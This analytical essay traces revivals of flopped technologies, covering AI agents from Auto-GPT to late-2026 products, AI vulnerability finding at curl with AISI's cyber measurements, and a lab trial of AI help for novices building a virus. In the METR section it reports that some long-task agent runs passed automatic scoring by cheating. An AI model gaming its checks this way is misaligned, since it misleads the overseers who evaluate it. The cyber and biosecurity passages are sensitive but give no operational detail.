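A cost trend can look smooth over decades even if the technology improves in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for such jumps in 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They defined a capability as one measured property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1% of products reached each year, and defined the frontier as the highest such level to date. They counted a substantial advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next.

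A study of 29 hand-picked capabilities found 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 of which (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. On average, 79% of the improvement over three years, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the first year.

They then tested whether the advances could have been predicted. For 204 capabilities, they trained a model on earlier years and used it to estimate the chance of an advance the following year. The simple version used four facts about the frontier's own history, such as how much it had recently moved and how long ago it last advanced. The larger version added 20 market indicators, including the number of products, competition between manufacturers and how typical products were changing.

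Adding the market indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a capability that advanced than to one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The indicators lowered this score by 0.042 on average. The model that included them was also overconfident. When it gave a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time.

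This is good evidence against relying on market activity to time an advance, but it has limits. The catalogues list what companies offered, not prices or sales volumes, so better market data might still help. The method also exaggerates jumps. A component that improved by 10% every year would never pass the 26% threshold, and where a year of data is missing, two years of progress can look like one leap. Most importantly, the study tracks specifications of components that were already on sale. None of them is a flop that came back, so the study applies to revivals only where they depend on a better component.

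VR was one such case, because it had to wait for better phone screens.

### How much warning the signs gave

The earliest signs were also the vaguest. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques 14 years before AlexNet, and VR had industrial uses long before the Rift. These uses were good reasons not to dismiss the technologies, but they didn't show when either would revive.

The more specific signs came only two or three years before the revivals. In 2009 and 2010, researchers showed that graphics chips could speed up the training of neural networks, and AlexNet followed in 2012. Deep networks beat older methods at recognising speech sounds three years before Google was using them for voice search. The first Rift development kit came three years before the consumer model. Apple bought the touchscreen company FingerWorks two years before the iPhone, though outsiders could not have known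 why.

The best-supported sign is therefore a measured improvement in the part that is holding a technology back, especially when another industry is paying for it. A forecaster who also knows what level the part has to reach can predict when it will get there to within a few years if the trend is fast and steady, but only to within a decade or so if it is slower or more erratic. The revival is harder to date, since another part may still be missing. When more resources are already producing better results at the task itself, the revival may be only two or three years away, though four cases are too few to make this a rule. Anyone who needs longer than that to prepare will have to start while the signs are still vague.

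## AI agents, from Auto-GPT to 2026

AI agents flopped in 2023 but were doing useful work within three years, a far faster recovery than any of the four older technologies. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person prompting each step.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, who had founded a small games and software company, released Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, according to Belcic in *What is AutoGPT?* It ran on OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-4, which was about two weeks old. The user typed a goal, and the program asked the model to split it into subtasks. The program then carried out the first subtask, for example by searching the web or writing a file, saved some notes, and asked the model what to do next. Developers call the software around the model a scaffold. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in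 Seattle, wrote a similar program called BabyAGI. He told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company.

Auto-GPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. It also caused alarm. Someone named a copy ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it only looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Some people who feared advanced AI hoped that crude agents would cause a small disaster, which might push governments to act before better agents arrived.

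Users found that Auto-GPT rarely finished difficult tasks. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that it often looped for long periods without a result, and that many developers thought it unsuitable for real products. Developers blamed its memory, because it lost track of what it had done and started the same subtask again. The standard GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, at a time. A step that used all 8,000 tokens then cost nearly 30 cents, so fifty such steps cost about $14 whether or not they achieved anything. Jina AI, a search software company, listed the cost and the looping among the obstacles to using Auto-GPT.

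Early test results matched users' experience. In November 2023 researchers from Meta and elsewhere published GAIA, a set of 466 questions that typically take several steps of searching and reasoning to answer. People got 92% right. Auto-GPT, running on GPT-4, answered about one in seven of the easiest questions and almost none of the harder ones.

In 2024 the start-up Humane promised that its $699 pin would do much of a smartphone's work by voice. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and the pins stopped working in February 2025 after HP bought most of the business. Rabbit promised that its $199 r1 would operate other companies' apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only four.

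The best argument for dismissing agents came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a March 2023 talk. He pointed out that a language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

### How small errors add up

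The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length of task with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | About 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
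| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles its success rate on a 20-step task and increases it about sixtyfold on a 100-step task, even though the change looks minor in tests of single steps. Steady progress in the model can therefore look like a sudden revival of the agent.

LeCun's formula was right, but the error rate did not have to stay fixed. Better models make fewer mistakes, and an agent can also repair some of its own. If 5% of steps fail and the agent corrects four out of five of those failures, only 1% of steps still fail, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second. Auto-GPT was very bad at this and often failed to notice that it was repeating itself. In LeCun's defence, later training methods could be called a redesign, but models that write one token at a time now complete far longer tasks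 than he seemed to think possible.

### What changed

In 2023, AI agents were limited mostly by the model rather than the scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later tested GPT-4 with its own scaffolds. GPT-4 still succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes, according to Wikipedia's table of METR's results.

Developers improved the models largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Long tasks of this kind give a model much more practice in using tools and recovering from errors than learning to predict text does. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on LessWrong, links the faster progress of recent years to this training. The essay forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once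 reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so quickly.

Context windows grew too, and by 2026 some models could take in a million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the standard GPT-4 of 2023. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) lists longer context windows among the causes of the gains. Scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now let a model run its code, read the error messages and try again. Developers made these changes at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

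### Measuring agents by the length of the task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, one of the measures in Todd's review of forecasts. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

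METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

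The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table combines its results with later ones, including figures from a review on the blog emptysqua.re and from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
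|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The slowdown that the LessWrong essay expected had not appeared by November 2026.

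The longest horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks. Thirty-one took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Its 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In addition, some apparent successes were cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had passed.

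Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given amount on METR's scale is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that nearly all tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for an AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so a modest improvement in the model was enough to lengthen it many times over.

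Time horizons also show that the step calculation is too simple. If every step carried the same risk, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Metavert puts it at a quarter to a tenth. For the best public models of early 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. The gap is probably wider than the calculation predicts mainly because tasks of the same length differ in kind. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed group, but the tasks an agent always fails need a better model or scaffold.

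### Agents in late 2026

Consumers can now buy roughly what Auto-GPT's users had hoped for. OpenAI's Dots, agents launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Subscribers in the United States can also approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Like Palm with its simplified alphabet, OpenAI has designed the product around a remaining weakness, in this case by having a person approve the step where a mistake would do the most harm.

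Cost was a bottleneck until very recently. Dots at first required a $100-a-month plan for personal use, and OpenAI's head of consumer products said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. On December 2 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Dots compete with Meta's assistant Muse, which Forlini describes as popular, and with a similar product from the start-up Instinct.

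Agents are much less reliable at ordinary office and research work than METR's time horizons suggest. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

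Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too much on METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on the chart are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google. Faisal gives Naam's horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam is right that METR's work week is not equivalent to a week of any employee's job. METR says the same on its own page, because its tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a company's history. But Naam's comparison partly reflects differences between the tasks, and employees may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

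The biggest gap is in work whose quality a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised. There was some progress on the design task, where METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" after every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. This weakness is less reassuring for tasks such as breaking into a computer, where an agent can easily check whether it has succeeded.

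### Who read the signs correctly

Some signs of a revival were visible in 2023. Agents could already do very short tasks, GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor, and companies were funding better models because chatbots were selling. METR did not publish the most useful sign, its time horizons, until 2025. A forecaster who had known them in March 2023 could have extended the trend, a doubling every seven months, from GPT-4's five minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes in February 2026. The real figure was over four times as long, but the forecast would have been far better than concluding that agents did not work.

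Enthusiasts were right about the direction agents would take. New Atlas' *The insane promise* called Auto-GPT an "early, but janky glimpse" of how autonomous AI would change people's lives, but it gave no date, so this was hardly a forecast. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for a model, and identified the short context window as a limit. He was right about the context window, but better training mattered more than better prompts.

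METR, then called ARC Evals, probably gave the best assessment of early agents. In August 2023, a team led by Megan Kinniment reported that agents had completed only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to whether an AI could spread and support itself without human help. The team nevertheless warned that its tests could not rule out these abilities in near-future agents. It had seen the agents make partial progress on some harder tasks, which a simple count of successes would have missed.

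Even with good measurements, the timing of progress was hard to forecast. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw reasonable arguments that reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that progress had been slower, and GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, instead underestimated progress. In January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already looked much too conservative. By November, METR's estimate was about a work week, close to the top of her range, though it came from a new set of tasks.

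## AI that finds software flaws

In early 2023, language models were worse than older tools at finding security flaws in software. Daniel Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October 2026, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports his project, curl, had received in recent months. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and determining whether a bug is one is often harder than finding it.

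### What people said in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities but was less effective than existing tools at finding new ones. It attributed this to the model's tendency to make things up and its short context window. The assessment was accurate, and forecasters could have tracked both bottlenecks.

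In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, which turned out to be about right. In May the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that models could solve simple security puzzles written for school students but struggled with university-level ones.

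The sharpest dispute that year was about attacking known flaws. In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given the public description of each one. Without the descriptions it could exploit only one. The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied in an essay titled "No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities". (A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't fixed yet.) Rohlf pointed out that working attacks on many of these flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web, so it might have copied an attack instead of devising one. The team had not released its prompts, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

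Rohlf's criticism of the experiment was sound, but it applied only to one agent in April 2024. Anyone who read the title as a forecast would have been wrong within two years.

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024), Stenberg complained about worthless AI-written reports, but he was sure that people would eventually use AI to find security problems productively. He added that "so far we have yet to find good examples of this". His assessment at the time was accurate and his forecast came true, though he gave no date.

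Google announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones.

### Worthless reports at curl

Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that it has thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its security team of about seven people assesses every reported flaw. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for valid reports. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, another 19% described ordinary bugs, and the rest described neither.

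Then chatbots made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. In May 2025 Stenberg said that the project had not received a single valid security report made with AI's help, and that it would ban anyone who sent "AI slop". By July about a fifth of the year's reports were slop, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Checking each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours.

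The first valid AI-assisted report came from Google's Big Sleep team on August 11, 2025, three months after Stenberg said there had been none. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer. The start-up AISLE, which sells its own AI scanner, reported a real vulnerability the same month. The developers made about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list alone, and Stenberg was impressed by how few of the findings were completely wrong. He thought the tools found so much partly because they could read all of the code. Older analyzers have to build the program first, and nobody can build curl in every combination of settings and operating systems.

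That August, AI systems had also searched curl for flaws that the organizers of a US government contest had planted in it. Stenberg later looked at some of these flaws and found them rather straightforward. The contest was therefore weaker evidence than Big Sleep's report, which described a flaw nobody had planted.

Worthless reports kept arriving too. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025, said that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was about to publish, but that two of that week's six reports were slop. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, January 2026) announced that the project would stop paying for reports because fewer than one in twenty was real. The Swedish news site etn.se reported in *cURL removes bug bounties* that the vast majority of AI-generated reports to the project were "pure nonsense".

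Both statements were true. But someone who followed only news about the bounty would have concluded that AI was useless for this work, even though it had started finding real flaws in curl five months earlier. Much of the slop came from people who had asked a chatbot for a vulnerability in the hope of a reward, so it was poor evidence of what specialists could do with AI.

### From slop to too many good reports

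Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 that reports had fallen off that month, though some AI slop still came in. In March the volume rose again and the quality was suddenly much better. In his April 11 newsletter, he wrote that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, and later that month he wrote that AI slop was no longer a problem.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
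|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 1 to 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Under 5% for the year |
| April 2026 | Just over double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | No figure |
| Week to November 21, 2026 | 8 | None |

The September 2025 volume comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and the last two rows come from his newsletters of October 24 and November 21, 2026. A single week with no confirmed flaws means little, especially since by then the project had become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

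Ending the bounty probably explains some of the improvement in quality, because people who only wanted money had less reason to submit reports. It can't explain why the number of real flaws reported rose so much. The project used to confirm about one vulnerability a month. It had published 45 in 2026 by September 18, according to that day's issue of Stenberg's newsletter, and it published another 24 in mid-October. On December 5 it had 19 more ready for its next release, which would bring the year's total to 88, compared with about 170 in all the years before 2026.

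When Stenberg asked on social media in April whether other projects had seen the same trend, people from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed nothing unusual had little reason to answer.

Most of the flaws are minor, but in October 2026 curl announced its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, as Stenberg reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). In his newsletter of November 14, 2026, he credits Anthropic with finding it, presumably with one of its models. AI tools also report many problems that would almost never occur in practice. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes models generating "crazy sequences" of options that no real program is likely to use.

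The best recent measurement comes from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that checks important open-source software. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team's verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

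The change recommended in the last of these would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem. The scanner was good at finding mistakes in the code but bad at judging which of them mattered for security. An attacker would also have to work out which ones mattered, so 45 claimed vulnerabilities are much less alarming than they sound.

### The Mythos scan

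In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organizations would get access at first, so that they could fix their software before others had the model. Anthropic also offered access to open-source projects. Stenberg accepted but never received it, and eventually someone else ran the scan and sent him the results.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After a few hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were behavior already described in the documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no sign that it was much better than earlier tools.

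Stenberg was right that one real flaw out of five findings labeled "confirmed" was a poor result. But the scan was a weak test of how Mythos compared with its predecessors. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone, as he acknowledged. It was also a single scan of one program, which its developers check unusually thoroughly.

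Plenty of flaws remained. In his June 12 newsletter, a month after his post, Stenberg wrote that the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits found one in a week's work, presumably using OpenAI's models. AISLE found six new ones, including the oldest security flaw ever reported in curl. That flaw must have been in the code when Mythos scanned it, so a clean result from one AI scan is weak evidence that a program is safe.

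### AISI's measurements

The curl record depends on who happened to look and what they chose to report. AISI gives successive models the same security tasks, which makes progress easier to measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%.

AISI also estimates time horizons for security work, as METR does for software, but focuses on the 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. It then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were well above both trends. AISI says it cannot yet tell whether these two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

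Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Reaching eight hours takes about five more doublings. A model would get there around the end of 2028 if the horizon doubled every eight months, and around August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Even the earlier date is more than a year after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. That model completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, though six tasks are too few to measure its horizon precisely, and AISI had timed few human experts on them.

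These results probably understate what the models can do, because AISI stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, or very roughly two million words. The cap keeps new results comparable with old ones. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, which requires finding the task length at which a model begins to fail.

An attacker can pay for more tokens than the cap allows. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the cap, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap. Recent models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so testing with a fixed cap understates the progress between them.

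In a separate test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, for simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had ever completed, in three of ten. The version AISI tested first did worse. A developer can therefore make a model noticeably more capable without changing its name, so an old test result can be out of date.

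The simulations were easier than most real attacks because the networks had no active defenders and the model started with network access. AISI's results are strong evidence of rapid improvement, but they don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

People disagree about how much of this progress came from the models and how much from the scaffolds around them, and many of them have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits if buyers believe that Mythos is exceptional. AISLE, which sells a scanner that can run on different models, argues from its record on curl that the system matters more than the model (AISLE, 2026). Stenberg sells support for curl, not scanners or models, and AISI is a government body with no product.

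The best evidence for AISLE's side is that its findings predate Mythos. By its own count, AISLE had contributed to 24 code changes in curl and found five published vulnerabilities before the bounty closed in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Specialists with good scaffolds were evidently finding real flaws with older models while people using chatbots were submitting low-quality AI-generated reports.

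But AISI's tests show that the models themselves improved. AISI used the same simple scaffold and token limit throughout, so better scaffolding cannot explain why the horizon still doubled every few months.

Better models and skilled use probably both mattered, at different stages. In 2025, experts with good scaffolds got useful results from models that were not reliable on their own. By May 2026, Stenberg wrote, all modern models were good at finding flaws, and anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could use them to do it. If this is right, a forecaster who tests a model with a simple scaffold can learn when ordinary users will have a capability, but experts may have had it for months by then.

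### How much warning there was

For each of four accurate statements about AI's weakness, the table shows how many months passed before curl received its first valid AI-assisted report and before Stenberg called such reports mostly good.

| Statement | Date | First valid report (August 2025) | Mostly good reports (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 is worse than existing tools at finding new flaws | March 2023 | 29 months | 37 months |
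| Stenberg: no good examples yet | January 2024 | 19 months | 27 months |
| Stenberg: no valid AI-assisted report yet | May 2025 | 3 months | 11 months |
| Stenberg: fewer than one report in twenty is real | January 2026 | Already past | 3 months |

Someone who started preparing when OpenAI published its assessment would have had about three years, while someone still reassured by Stenberg's statement of May 2025 would have had less than one. Stenberg's statement was true, and he had better evidence than almost anyone. But a statement that something has never worked can remain true until the day it first works, so people who rely on it may get no warning.

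Narrow successes by specialists were a better signal. AI-assisted reports to curl became mostly good 17 months after Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite was made public and eight months after its first report to curl. AISI's results on apprentice-level tasks also rose throughout this period. These signs weren't enough to predict when the change would come, but they all correctly indicated improvement while most of the reports reaching curl were still worthless.

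These intervals cover only people who reported what they found. An attacker who discovered a flaw with AI in 2025 would have kept quiet, so harmful use could have begun earlier than public reports show. Stenberg warned in April 2026 that it was probably a good time for attackers, who could use the same tools before projects fixed their flaws and users installed the fixes.

By then the bottleneck for defenders was people, because AI could produce reports faster than a handful of maintainers could check them. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on security reports. In *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. He acknowledged that attackers probably would not stop during that month.

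## AI help for novices in the biology laboratory

AI agents and AI bug-hunters had both recovered from their early failures by 2026, but people still disagree about whether AI can coach a beginner through laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti writes in an essay for METR. Biosecurity researchers worried that such a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The score doesn't show whether it could, because a beginner also has to ask the right questions, recognize a bad answer and do the work by hand. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as web search.

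### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift so far, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

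The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to work out which equipment and supplies they needed. The scientists who scored the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The task rates below come from Active Site's own summary.

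| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row amounts to four people with AI and five without, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly worse overall despite doing better at most tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task. If success at the virus task had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The real figures were higher, so a few capable people probably succeeded at everything, and the internet group may have had one more of them by chance.

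Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubled success rate) are well inside that interval, so the trial rules out neither. The model gave an 85% chance that AI helped at least a little, and a multiplier above 2.62 is unlikely.

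The interval is wide because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The team had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 9.1%, or 1.4 times the internet group's.

The trial is much better evidence about how far novices got in absolute terms. For the core tasks alone, the top of the model's interval was 2.35. Starting from the internet group's rate, only about 15% of novices would have finished them even if AI had helped that much. So in mid-2025, AI did not make most beginners competent in eight weeks.

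The AI group did get further. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they sound because they are not independent: anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Partial progress like this was an early sign of improvement in AI agents, but nobody yet knows whether it will lead to more people finishing in the laboratory.

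### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column of the table shows each group's AI forecast divided by its internet forecast.

| Who | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
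| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, especially those with AI. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But the trial doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about the relative benefit of AI. Forecasters overall predicted a ratio of 2.3, which is just inside the model's interval for the core tasks, and virologists predicted 1.3, which is close to the model's central estimate of 1.32.

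The result made many of them less worried. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

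Forecasts fell sharply after one disappointing trial. The full group had expected 27% to finish with the models of 2025, but the median forecast after the trial was 11%, even with the models of 2030. How far a null result should move a forecast depends partly on why the AI group failed. A forecast of 11% is reasonable if the main obstacle was poor manual skill, but probably much too low if it was bad advice, because AI advice is improving quickly.

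### The case for hands-on skill

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words and usually learn by practice. A beginner who has read that a sample must be kept sterile may still contaminate it. On this view, a better chatbot won't help beginners much.

Some of the trial's results fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

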